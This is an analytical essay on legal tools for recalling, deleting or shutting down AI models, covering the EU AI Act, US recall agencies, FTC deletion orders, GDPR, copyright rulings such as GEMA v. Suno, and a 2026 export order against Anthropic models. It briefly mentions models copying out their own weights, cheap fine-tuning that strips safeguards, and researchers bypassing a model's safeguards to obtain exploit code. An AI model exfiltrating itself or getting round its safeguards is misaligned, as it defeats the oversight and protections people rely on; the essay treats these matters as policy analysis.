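The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models recognises that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards, documentation and warnings before they publish the weights. The Commission's power to restrict supply would also be most effective before publication, while the provider still has the only copies.

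### When a leaked model has no provider

A leak can leave the Commission with no one to send a recall request to. If an intruder steals a model that its developer has never offered to customers or used to provide a service, the developer is not the model's provider, because it never placed the model on the market. The intruder, who neither developed the model nor had it developed, isn't the provider either. The model may even fall outside the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, because its developer had used it only for research.

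If a model was available as a hosted service before its weights were stolen, the developer is already its provider, because the European Commission counts offering access over the internet as placing a model on the market. The Commission could ask the developer to shut down the service or improve the model, but a shutdown would have no effect on the stolen copies. The developer also wouldn't have a list of people who had downloaded them.

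The developer would at least have to report the theft if the model posed systemic risk. The guidelines treat the theft of a model's weights as a serious incident, including when the model copies its own weights out. The Commission could then warn hubs and businesses, but the reporting duty would not give it the power to make them delete anything.

A European company might build a commercial service on the leaked model. Under the guidelines, if a developer makes a model available outside the EU and clearly excludes its use in the EU, but another company builds a system on it and sells that system in the EU, the Commission treats the second company as the model's provider. The Commission might apply the same reasoning to a company using a leaked model, but that company could argue that the guideline doesn't fit because the developer never offered the model to anyone.

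### When someone modifies the model

The European Commission says that people who fine-tune a model become providers of the new version only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, it asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

For the model in the five-holder case, the threshold would be a third of 6.3 × 10²⁴, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Suppose someone removes its safeguards by fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens. The same formula gives:

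6 × 70 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

The threshold is 50,000 times higher. By this measure, the person who made the model dangerous would not become its provider.

If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the guidelines use a third of 10²⁵ operations instead if the original has systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ if it does not. The safeguard-removing fine-tune would still be far below either figure.

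The Commission chose this test because a modification that uses a lot of computing usually involves a lot of new data and may produce a substantially different model. The test also spares most people who make small changes from complying with rules designed for large developers. It works badly for safeguards, because removing them takes very little computing but can greatly change what users can get the model to do.

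The European Commission could argue under its broader test that removing the safeguards significantly changed the model's systemic risk. The guidelines call the computing threshold "indicative" and require a case-by-case assessment. But a modifier would defend itself by quoting the Commission's *General FAQ*, which says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they exceed the one-third threshold.

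If a company used enough computing to modify a systemic-risk model that it became the provider of the modified version, the European Commission would presume that this version also had systemic risk. The company would have to notify the Commission, which could ask it to recall the modified version. A hobbyist who uploads a modified model for free, outside any commercial activity, is unlikely to be a provider, however much computing the modification used.

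### What the open-source exemptions cover

The AI Act exempts providers of some open-source models from some duties, but not from Article 93. They do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or give information to companies that build systems on the model, and those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative inside it. All of these providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. None of the exemptions applies to a model with systemic risk.

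To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. It must also let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. A licence does not qualify if it permits only research or noncommercial use, or if it requires large companies to get separate permission. However, the European Commission allows proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously threaten public safety, security or fundamental rights.

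Alibaba's Qwen models released under Apache 2.0 would probably meet the licence condition, but Meta's Llama models probably would not, because their licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate licence.

Exempting foreign providers from appointing a representative could make a recall harder. If a small foreign developer published a model that turned out to be dangerous, the Commission might have no one in the EU to contact. The Commission could end the exemption by designating the model as having systemic risk, but it would still have to find the developer and persuade it to act.

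The guidelines describe free and open-source licensing as licensing that "makes use of copyright". That description is awkward for weights that may not be protected by copyright, but the Commission's recall power doesn't depend on the licence.

### National authorities, distributors and websites

Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, which check products from toys to machinery. Their powers come mainly from Regulation 2019/1020, which the AI Act extends to AI systems. They can require companies to fix, withdraw or recall a system. Under the regulation, they can also order a product destroyed or made inoperable, which would suit a robot containing a dangerous model.

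These authorities can act against more kinds of company than the Commission can under Article 93. The AI Act's definition of "operator" includes importers, distributors and deployers as well as providers. A distributor is anyone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who makes an AI system available on the EU market. If an app store sold a dangerous AI system, an authority could order the store to stop selling it even if the provider had disappeared.

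The Act's definitions of importer and distributor mention only AI systems, so a hub that offers only a weights file is probably not a distributor. If it also offered a ready-to-use chatbot built on those weights, an authority could argue more strongly that it was distributing a system.

A national authority can also order a website to remove content about a product or display a warning, if the product presents a serious risk and nothing else would be effective. If the site refuses, the authority can ask internet companies to restrict access to it. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation gives online marketplaces two working days to obey an order to remove a dangerous consumer product. But it defines a marketplace as a service where consumers make contracts to buy products from traders, so a hub offering free downloads could reasonably argue that it isn't one.

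National authorities cannot yet use all the AI Act's grounds for action. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the EU delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as employment and law enforcement until December 2, 2027. Rules for AI safety components in regulated products will apply from August 2, 2028.

A newer ban gives authorities a more immediate reason to act against some derivative models. It covers AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and providers had until December 2, 2026 to comply. An authority could order a company to withdraw an app made for this purpose, but the underlying image model would stay online, and someone else could build another app with it.

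A recall might also help people use the notice procedure in the Digital Services Act. If a provider ignored the Commission's request to stop supplying a model, continued distribution of the model could count as illegal content, and anyone could report the file to the hub hosting it. A copy uploaded by someone else would be a harder case, because the request binds only the provider.

### Recall powers in the United States

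The main US recall agencies regulate physical products and software connected with them. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can order a manufacturer, distributor or retailer to stop supplying a hazardous consumer product and offer a repair, replacement or refund. It usually has to hold a hearing first, so it negotiates most recalls with the companies.

The consumer safety statute covers "articles" that people use at home, at school or for recreation. A robot vacuum cleaner is an article, but a downloadable model may not be. If the CPSC could show that it is, a hub might have duties as well. In 2024 the agency decided that Amazon was a distributor of more than 400,000 products that other companies had sold through its storage and delivery service. Amazon challenged the decision in court in 2025. Like Amazon, a hub stores and delivers other people's products, though it delivers copies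 and keeps the original.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is responsible for car recalls. If a vehicle or its equipment has a safety defect, including a software defect, the manufacturer must notify the owners and fix it free of charge. State registration records help manufacturers find current owners, including second-hand buyers. No comparable register exists for people who have copies of an AI model.

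The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a company to stop distributing a medical device, and to tell hospitals and doctors to stop using it, if the device would probably cause serious harm or death. After giving the company a chance to be heard, the FDA can also order a recall. The statute excludes devices held by individuals from the recall and requires the FDA to arrange for people at risk to be notified instead.

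Software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. A general-purpose model doesn't become one merely because it can answer medical questions.

None of these three recall powers clearly covers a general-purpose model supplied on its own, although each can apply to a product that contains one. In November 2025, for example, researchers at the consumer group PIRG found that Kumma, an AI teddy bear running on GPT-4o, would discuss sex and tell children where to find knives. The toy's maker suspended sales, and OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models. GPT-4o remained available to other customers. (An order that the US government made in June 2026 about a hosted model is often called a recall, but it was a shutdown order and not a product recall.)

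### Why a software recall works for cars

Cars are one of the few products that a manufacturer can repair remotely in large numbers. In February 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because its driver-assistance software could let them roll slowly through stop signs. Tesla disabled the feature with a remote update, so owners did not have to visit a garage.

This worked because Tesla knew which cars had the software and could contact them over the internet. Its cars are also designed to accept only updates that carry the company's digital signature. Owners can't easily reinstall an older version, and most have no reason to try.

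A provider of downloaded weights has none of these advantages. Even if it packaged the weights with a program that checked for updates, a user could run them in another program that didn't.

A remote update can fail to fix the problem. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars to add warnings and controls to Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. The following April, NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked, partly because updated cars had continued to crash. Tesla could send those cars another update remotely, whereas the provider of an open-weight model would have to persuade its users again to switch to a new version.

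### Pressure from product liability

Providers may also recall models because they fear having to compensate people who are hurt. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury or loss, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

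A developer might argue that bare weights are information, not software. The directive's introductory text excludes the content of digital files, such as e-books and mere source code. But it also counts AI systems as software, and weights determine much of such a system's output. A claimant would therefore have a much stronger case over a working chatbot than over a weights file on its own.

The directive gives manufacturers a reason to keep fixing products they can still update. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. It loses that defence if the defect exists because it didn't provide a necessary safety update while the product was still under its control. This clearly affects providers of hosted models. A provider of open weights can publish an update but can't install it, and courts may disagree about whether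 being able to publish one counts as control.

Courts must take a recall into account when they decide whether a product was defective, so a provider may worry that announcing one will help the people suing it. But leaving a dangerous model in circulation could bring many more claims.

The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a model would probably be exempt. A company that publishes free weights to attract customers to its paid services would have a weaker claim to the exemption. If a manufacturer builds exempt software into a commercial product, an injured person can sue the manufacturer but not the hobbyist.

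Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, can become liable as a manufacturer. The directive has no one-third computing test, so a company that removed a model's safeguards and sold the result could be liable as its manufacturer even if it wasn't the provider under the AI Act.

Liability would be less effective after a cyberattack on a hospital. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the hospital could not recover its own losses. An injured patient might have a claim, but would have to connect the injury to a defect in a particular model. If the model had been leaked, the developer could also defend itself by proving that it never placed the model on the market.

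### Recall and the five holders

The table applies EU law to the five-holder case, assuming that the developer offers the model commercially in the EU.

| Holder | Likely position under EU law | What a recall could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Provider of the model | The Commission can ask it to stop serving and supplying the model, warn known users and offer a corrected version |
| The model hub | Host, but probably not a provider or distributor of the bare weights | It may remove the file at the developer's request, but Article 93 does not oblige it to |
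| The cloud company | Host if a customer uploaded the model, or possibly provider of an AI system if it sells its own service | A national authority could order it to fix or withdraw a system that breaks the Act |
| The business | Deployer, if it uses the model professionally in the EU | It can install the corrected version, and a national authority may be able to require action if its system breaks the Act |
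| The anonymous person abroad | Usually outside the Act if the use is personal | They can ignore the recall |

If the developer published the weights, the Commission could reasonably ask it to contact everyone who had registered to download them. After a theft, the developer could warn the public but would have no list of who had copies. In either case, a business using the model would be more likely to cooperate if the developer offered a corrected model that did the same work.

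If the developer had shut down by then, the Commission would have no provider to ask for a recall, even if the cloud company and the business were still running the model.

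## Orders to delete a model because of how it was trained

A recall concerns what a model may do to people now. Other laws apply to how the developer built the model, and a few of them allow an order to destroy it. These laws protect people who never owned the weights, such as those whose family photos, forum posts or songs ended up in the training data.

These laws apply because of how a model was trained, whether or not it is dangerous. A court could order a company to destroy a harmless music generator, but it could not use these laws against a model that helps people attack hospitals if the developer trained it lawfully.

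### The FTC's deletion orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The ban dates from 1938 and does not mention AI models. The FTC reasons that a company should not keep what it built from data it got by deceiving people. Deleting only the data would leave the company with most of the benefit, because a trained model works without the data. Lawyers call an order to delete the model "algorithmic disgorgement", after the older practice of making wrongdoers give up their profits.

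The first case concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained Facebook data through a personality quiz. People who took the quiz were told it would not collect their names or other identifying information, but it collected identifying information from at least 250,000 of them and from tens of millions of their Facebook friends. In December 2019 the FTC ordered the company to destroy the data and any algorithms or equations derived even partly from it. By then the company was bankrupt and had not defended itself. Its former chief executive and the quiz's developer accepted similar duties in separate settlements.

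Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, told users that it would not apply facial recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but for most users the feature was on by default and they could not turn it off. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, and used faces from users' photos to develop facial recognition technology that it sold to businesses. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the photos from closed accounts, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without consent, and every model it had developed with users' photos or videos. The company, by then called Paravision, said that its latest model didn't use that data, so the order may have had little effect on its business.

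In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case over a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The companies had collected children's information without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. They paid a $1.5 million penalty and had to destroy the information along with any models or algorithms built from it.

Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. The system often matched innocent customers to photos of suspects, and staff followed them, searched them or called the police. Rite Aid was at fault for how it used the technology as well as how it handled the photos. The 2023 settlement banned the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the photos and any models or algorithms derived from them, and tell other companies that had received them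 to do the same.

Later settlements cover other kinds of data. In February 2024 the antivirus company Avast agreed to delete browsing records it had sold through a subsidiary, and any algorithms derived from them. In December 2024 the FTC announced a settlement that required Gravy Analytics, a data broker, to delete its past location data and the products built from it. None of these orders appears to have involved a large language model or weights that anyone could download.

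### Who an FTC order binds

An FTC order binds the company it names, that company's successors, and people who work with the company and know about the order. Breaking a final order can bring a penalty of more than $50,000 per violation. But if Everalbum had published its facial recognition model, a stranger who had downloaded it could have kept it. Rite Aid's order went somewhat further by requiring the company to contact others, but those it contacted were not necessarily under an order themselves.

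The FTC could bring a new case against another business that had the model, but it would have to show that this business had also acted unfairly or deceptively. Using weights that someone else trained improperly might not be enough.

It is also unclear whether the FTC could force an unwilling company to destroy a model. Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid all settled, and nobody defended Cambridge Analytica, so no court had to decide the question in those cases. The developer of an expensive model would have good reason to fight such an order.

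### When a model contains personal data

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) controls what organisations may do with personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. Each member state has an authority that can order an organisation to erase such data. If weights contain personal data, storing or running the model counts as using that data, and the authority may have power over everyone who does so for professional purposes.

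The European Data Protection Board, which brings these authorities together, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. It adopted the opinion in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's authority. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that someone could extract that person's data from the model directly or that the model would reveal the data in answer to a query, even by accident. When judging this, authorities have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

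An authority would look at how the developer selected and cleaned the data, what it did during training to limit memorisation, and how well the model resisted known attacks. It would also consider who has access to the model, because people with the weights can test it far more thoroughly than customers of a hosted service can. A developer that publishes its weights will therefore usually find it harder to show that the model is anonymous.

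Under the Board's opinion, the authority can fine a developer that broke the law in training a model, restrict use of the model for a time, or order the developer to erase the data it used unlawfully. If erasing only that data is not possible, the authority can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided this is proportionate.

The Board also said that a company adopting someone else's model should make an appropriate check of whether the developer trained it lawfully, if the weights still contain personal data. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, even if the training was unlawful. A developer can therefore weaken the case for deletion by making personal data hard enough to recover from the model.

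### The argument that weights hold no personal data

Hamburg's data protection authority had taken the opposite view in a July 2024 discussion paper, arguing that a large language model stores no personal data. It reasoned that the weights record only mathematical relationships among tokens, which are often fragments of words, and that no one can locate a particular person's details in them. On this view, people have rights over a chatbot's output about them and over the training data, but they cannot demand that anyone correct or erase the weights.

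Storing text as tokens is weak evidence that a model contains no personal data. An ordinary text file also contains only numbers that stand for characters, but a list of patients in such a file is still personal data. It matters more whether someone can recover the information with reasonable effort. Hamburg's authority thought that the known attacks usually took too much effort to count. That may be right for a person who appears in one forum post but wrong for someone whose details appear on thousands of pages.

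In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on whether the holder can reasonably identify the people concerned. The case involved coded comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed bank, not AI. If authorities apply the same reasoning to weights, they would have to assess what each holder could realistically extract, and a ruling about the developer's copy might not apply to other copies.

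### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Copyright could apply to more people than either of these laws, because copying a work without permission can be unlawful whoever does it. Developers usually copy works to train on them, and courts disagree about whether that is lawful. For people who hold a finished model, liability depends mainly on whether the weights themselves contain a copy.

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. By the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence the model was trained in the UK, and it dropped its claims about training and the model's outputs, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. The remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which concerns importing or dealing in infringing copies that somebody else made.

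According to European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), Getty had to prove that someone had imported the model into the UK, or had possessed, sold or offered it there. It also had to prove that the model was both an "article" and an "infringing copy", and that Stability knew or had reason to believe it was an infringing copy. On November 4, 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an article need not be a physical object. But the claim failed because she found that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are purely the product of patterns learned in training.

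Getty has permission to appeal. Tobitt (2025) reports that it argues something can be an infringing copy even if it never contained a copy. British law also treats an imported article as infringing if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright, and Getty says this applies to Stable Diffusion. If Getty wins on this point, a rightholder could have a claim over imported weights without showing that the weights contain memorised material.

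### GEMA v. OpenAI

A week after the London ruling, a court in Munich reached a different result in a case about OpenAI's models. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, had sued the company over nine songs whose lyrics ChatGPT reproduced in answer to simple requests. The court compared these answers with the lyrics in the training data and ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex, according to PwC's *LG München*. The court concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics, and that a memorised lyric in the weights is a copy under German law.

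The judgment (LG München I, 2025) ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models without GEMA's consent, as the court found it had done in GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each violation could bring a fine of up to €250,000. OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court.

The London and Munich decisions conflict less than their results suggest, because the courts had different evidence before them. The London judge found no copy of Getty's works in the weights, whereas the Munich judges found copies of the lyrics. Memorisation varies from work to work, and a model may hold a famous song that appears on thousands of websites but nothing recognisable of a photograph it processed once.

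### GEMA v. Suno

GEMA's second case produced a more detailed account of how a claimant can prove memorisation. The defendant was Suno, an American company whose hosted service generates songs from written instructions. GEMA sued over the music, but not the lyrics, of five songs and the refrain of a sixth.

GEMA's staff and lawyers gave Suno each song's original lyrics, its title and a general style such as "Disco, late 70s". They gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. They then entered the same prompt repeatedly, and each prompt produced two recordings. Munich Regional Court I (2026) gives the number of prompts for each song, from which the number of recordings follows:

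| Song | Identical prompts | Recordings generated |
|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | 176 | 352 |
| "Big in Japan" | 124 | 248 |
| "Daddy Cool" | 14 | 28 |
| "Forever Young" | 12 | 24 |
| "Rasputin" | 8 | 16 |
| "Mambo No. 5" (refrain) | 4 | 8 |

For each song, GEMA submitted the one recording that showed the copying most clearly. The judges compared it with the original by ear and with the help of written scores. For "Atemlos", for example, they found that the melody of the refrain was nearly identical and the tempo and key were the same.

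Suno objected that GEMA had provoked these results by repeatedly entering complete lyrics. The court replied that lyrics don't determine a tune, since the same words would fit a slow ballad or a fast dance song. It added that repeating a prompt doesn't steer the model, because the probabilities stay the same each time.

Repetition makes it easier to find a rare result. If each recording independently has a 1% chance of closely resembling the original, the chance of at least one close match in *n* recordings is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 8% for the eight recordings for "Mambo No. 5" and about 97% for the 352 for "Atemlos". GEMA said that it had obtained other infringing recordings of the same songs but did not submit them, so nobody outside the case can tell how often a match occurred.

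Even one close match to the tune of "Atemlos" in 352 attempts is good evidence of memorisation, because a model that had not absorbed the tune would be most unlikely to produce it at all. It is much weaker evidence of what an ordinary user would hear. The court made a similar distinction. It rejected GEMA's claim that Suno made the songs available on demand, because a user who may need 176 prompts can't get the song whenever they choose, but it found that Suno had communicated the songs to the public in a broader sense.

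### The ruling on stored weights

Suno argued that its weights contained learned patterns, not songs, and that the file was too small to store even 1% of the training data. The court answered that GEMA had to prove its case only for six works, not for the rest of the training data. It compared the weights with an MP3 file, which discards much of a recording but still counts as a copy. The weights can be a copy even if the song is spread across many parameters and recovering it takes special knowledge or full access to the weights.

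The last part of this reasoning matters particularly for downloaded models. A hosted service can add a filter that rejects well-known lyrics, as Suno says it has done. The filter changes what users hear, but under the court's reasoning the weights still contain the copy.

EU law lets people copy works for text and data mining (analysing them automatically to find patterns) unless the rightholder has objected. The court accepted that this exception can cover the copies a developer makes when preparing training data. It held that the exception does not cover copies that stay in the model, because they serve no further analysis. Suno could not have relied on the exception anyway, because it had bypassed YouTube's download protection to get the recordings.

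Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) criticize this approach in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, arguing that finding information in a model does not prove that the model contains a copy in the legal sense. They compare the weights to an encrypted PDF to which nobody has the key. That file holds as much information as the readable version but arguably isn't a copy. They also point out that people who extract text from a model often supply part of it themselves, for instance by entering a passage from *The Great Gatsby* to get the next one.

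Their objection has some force against tests in which the user supplies most of the answer. It is weaker against GEMA's test, because the lyrics contained none of the music that Suno reproduced. The encrypted file is also a poor comparison for a model that anyone can prompt, because the ordinary program for running the model does most of the decoding.

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts to take the middle position that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. Under that test, a song that appears after four prompts might count as a copy, while one that needs 176 might not. They consider this approach unsatisfying as policy but the most likely result under current law. They report that no US court has yet decided the question.

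An EU-wide answer on whether weights contain copies may also have to wait. The Court of Justice is considering its first case on generative AI, a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google over its Gemini chatbot. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (November 3, 2026) advised the court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. It discussed them anyway and concluded that training involves copying. The opinion does not bind the judges, but if they follow it, national courts will have to keep deciding for themselves whether weights contain copies.

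### Injunctions and destruction

GEMA did not ask for the destruction of Suno's model, and the court did not order it. Suno must stop storing the six works in model weights in Germany, stop offering the German public a model that contains them, and stop producing the infringing outputs. The court also applied US law to Suno's training in the United States, rejected its fair use defence, and prohibited it from copying the songs there for training. Suno must also disclose its use of four of the works and the revenue it earned from them, and pay damages.

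The ruling about storage depended on where the weights were. Suno had used edge servers, which are placed close to users so that the service responds quickly, and some of them were in Germany. After the hearing, Suno stated that it no longer kept any weights in the country. The court disregarded the statement because it came too late, and added that the statement would not have been enough without a binding promise to pay a penalty for any repetition. Suno can still comply with the ban on German storage by moving the weights abroad, which would let it keep the whole model.

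The judgment was not final when Reed Smith (2026) described it. GEMA can enforce the order in the meantime if it deposits security of €150,000 for each of the four parts of the injunction. The security would compensate Suno if a higher court reversed the decision.

Section 98 of the German Copyright Act lets a rightholder demand the destruction of unlawful copies that an infringer owns or possesses, unless this would be disproportionate. Suno trained on millions of recordings, so a judge might well think it disproportionate to destroy the whole model over six songs if Suno could remove them another way.

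American courts have a similar power under section 503 of the Copyright Act. During a lawsuit, a judge can impound copies that the claimant says are unlawful. In a final judgment, the judge can order their destruction "or other reasonable disposition". The section also covers masters, film negatives and other articles that can be used to make infringing copies. A rightholder could therefore argue that a judge may order the destruction of weights that produce infringing songs, even if the weights are not copies themselves. The judge would not have to agree, and the model's many lawful uses would count heavily against destruction.

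The New York Times asked the court to order models deleted in its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Most claimants seem to want money more than deletion. In 2025 Anthropic settled a case about pirated books by agreeing to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files, but the terms did not require it to destroy any model.

### A songwriter's claim over other people's copies

Lemley and Cooper conclude that, under US law, anyone who downloads weights containing a copy of a song makes another copy of the song. They give the example of someone who downloads the weights of one of Meta's Llama 3 models to a company server. If those weights contain a copyrighted work, the download can infringe copyright even if nobody ever prompts the model to reproduce the work, although fair use may excuse it.

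A songwriter could have a right that the developer probably lacks. American judges are unlikely to find that a developer has copyright in its own weights, and trade secret protection ends when the weights become public. The songwriter clearly has copyright in the song and can enforce it even against people with whom they have no contract. The developer's open-source licence doesn't change this, because the developer could not give permission on the songwriter's behalf.

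To get an injunction in Germany, the claimant would not have to show that the holder knew about the song or was careless, although both matter for damages. The *Suno* court held that one co-author can seek an injunction without the others, and GEMA got injunctions over "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young" although one of the three writers had not signed its agreement. In principle, one co-author of a single memorised song could therefore demand that every business in Germany stop storing a popular open-weight model.

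Several things make this result less likely in practice, including exceptions for private use. Germany lets individuals make a few copies of a work for private purposes, unless the source is obviously unlawful. A hobbyist could argue that it isn't obvious that a weights file contains a song. That argument would be harder to make once a court's ruling on the same model was widely known. Britain has no general exception for private copying, since a court struck down a short-lived one in 2015. In the United States, a hobbyist would have to rely on fair use.

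Proving that a model has memorised a work is in one respect easier with published weights than with a hosted service, because the claimant can download the file and test it without limits. In 2025 a team that included Lemley and Cooper found that Llama 3.1 70B, a model the same size as the one in the five-holder case, had memorised the first *Harry Potter* book almost entirely. But the claimant has to test the version that the holder uses, because fine-tuning or compression may have weakened its memorisation of a particular work. A result for one model also does not show what another has memorised.

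The claimant also has to find the holders. German rightholders have for years traced people who share films over BitTorrent by recording their IP addresses and getting court orders that make internet providers identify the customers. A claimant could trace people who share weights over BitTorrent the same way, but not someone who passes on a copy by USB stick.

Suing can also be expensive. GEMA sued Suno in January 2025 and won in July 2026, after submitting several expert opinions on the music. It could spread the cost across its members and hope for licence income from the whole industry. A single songwriter who sued a small business might spend far more than the song earns.

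Rightholders also tend to want payment rather than deletion. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* presents the *Suno* ruling as confirmation that AI companies must get and pay for a licence. The court noted that Suno could avoid the injunction by getting a licence. Like a trade secret settlement, a licence would end the claim without making a dangerous model safer.

### Whether unlearning could replace deletion

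Deleting a model also destroys everything it learned lawfully. Researchers have therefore tried to remove only selected material from a trained model, an approach called machine unlearning. The reliable method is to retrain the model without the material, but this can cost almost as much as the original training. Cheaper methods fine-tune the weights so that the model stops producing the material.

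In 2023 two Microsoft researchers, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich, tried to make a small Llama 2 model forget the *Harry Potter* books. Their fine-tuning took about one hour on a single graphics processor, while the original training took more than 184,000 processor-hours. The altered model mostly stopped recalling the books and did about as well as before on standard tests. Other researchers later got it to recall some of the material.

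A model can stop producing information that it still retains. Zhang and colleagues showed this in 2024 by compressing models after unlearning. With several unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget before compression, and 83% after compression to four bits per weight. The unlearning had changed the weights so slightly that this routine rounding largely undid it.

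Whether unlearning would satisfy an order depends on what the order is for. The *Suno* injunction prohibits storing particular songs, so a model that no longer contains them would comply. Suno would have to show that the songs were gone from the weights, so filtering the outputs wouldn't be enough. A data protection authority could likewise accept unlearning that made a person's data practically impossible to recover. Because the authority has to choose a proportionate measure, it might have to consider unlearning first.

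The FTC's orders are instead meant to take away what a company gained by misusing data. Everalbum had to delete its models because it had benefited from photos it had no right to use in that way. If it had only removed traces of individual faces, its facial recognition system would still have been better because of those photos. Only deleting the models, or retraining them without the photos, would have removed that advantage.

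As with any other correction to a published model, copies of the old version keep the song until each holder replaces them.

### Deletion orders and the five holders

Suppose that the developer in the five-holder case collected some of its training data by deceiving American consumers, and that the weights contain a Dutch nurse's home address and a German songwriter's tune. Each of these wrongs could support a different claim.

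| Holder | FTC | EU data protection authority | Songwriter in a German court |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Can seek destruction of the model and the data | Can order erasure of the model if milder measures won't do | Can demand that it stop storing the tune in Germany, and destroy copies there if that is proportionate |
| The model hub | Not bound by the developer's order, but may receive a request to delete | Position unclear, because the hub stores the file without necessarily using the data in it | Possible claim over copies on German servers, subject to legal protection for hosts |
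| The cloud company | Not bound unless it works with the developer and knows of the order | Can act against it if it chose the model and runs its own service | Claim over copies on German servers, with the same protection for hosts if a customer uploaded the model |
| The business | Same as for the cloud company | Can act against it, especially if it never checked how the developer trained the model | Claim over its copy in Germany, even if it knew nothing about the tune |
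| The anonymous person abroad | No realistic power | None over purely personal use | None if the copy never enters Germany, and perhaps a private-use defence if it does |

It makes little difference to the songwriter whether an intruder stole the weights or the developer published them. The songwriter's claim would also survive the developer's bankruptcy, because it never depended on the developer's rights. If the developer no longer existed, a songwriter might be the only private person able to ask a German court to have the business's copy destroyed.

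## Government orders to shut down a hosted model

In June 2026 a letter from the US government led Anthropic to switch off two of the world's most capable models within hours. Nobody had to prove anything about the training data or show who owned the weights. Both models were hosted, so Anthropic only had to cut off access. By comparison, GEMA waited 18 months for its ruling against Suno.

### The Fable and Mythos order

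Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it would need a licence to export either model to any country or release it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was needed, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The term "foreign person" generally covers anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident, and any organisation incorporated outside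 the US, so the restriction applied to a bank in London, a Canadian tourist in Chicago and some of Anthropic's own staff.

The letter's terms would still have allowed Americans to use the models. But Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality as their requests came in, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

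The department lifted the restriction in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos to a list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, but it did not apply to Fable. On June 30, the department ended the controls on both models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day.

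### Two accounts of the risk

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing. The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify flaws in software. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the government's side of the story, as told by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused. He said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and presented the export order as a reluctant last resort.

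If Sacks was right, the danger was serious. Anthropic says that Mythos finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A bypass that completely removed Fable's safeguards would have given the same abilities to anyone with an account, including foreign intelligence services.

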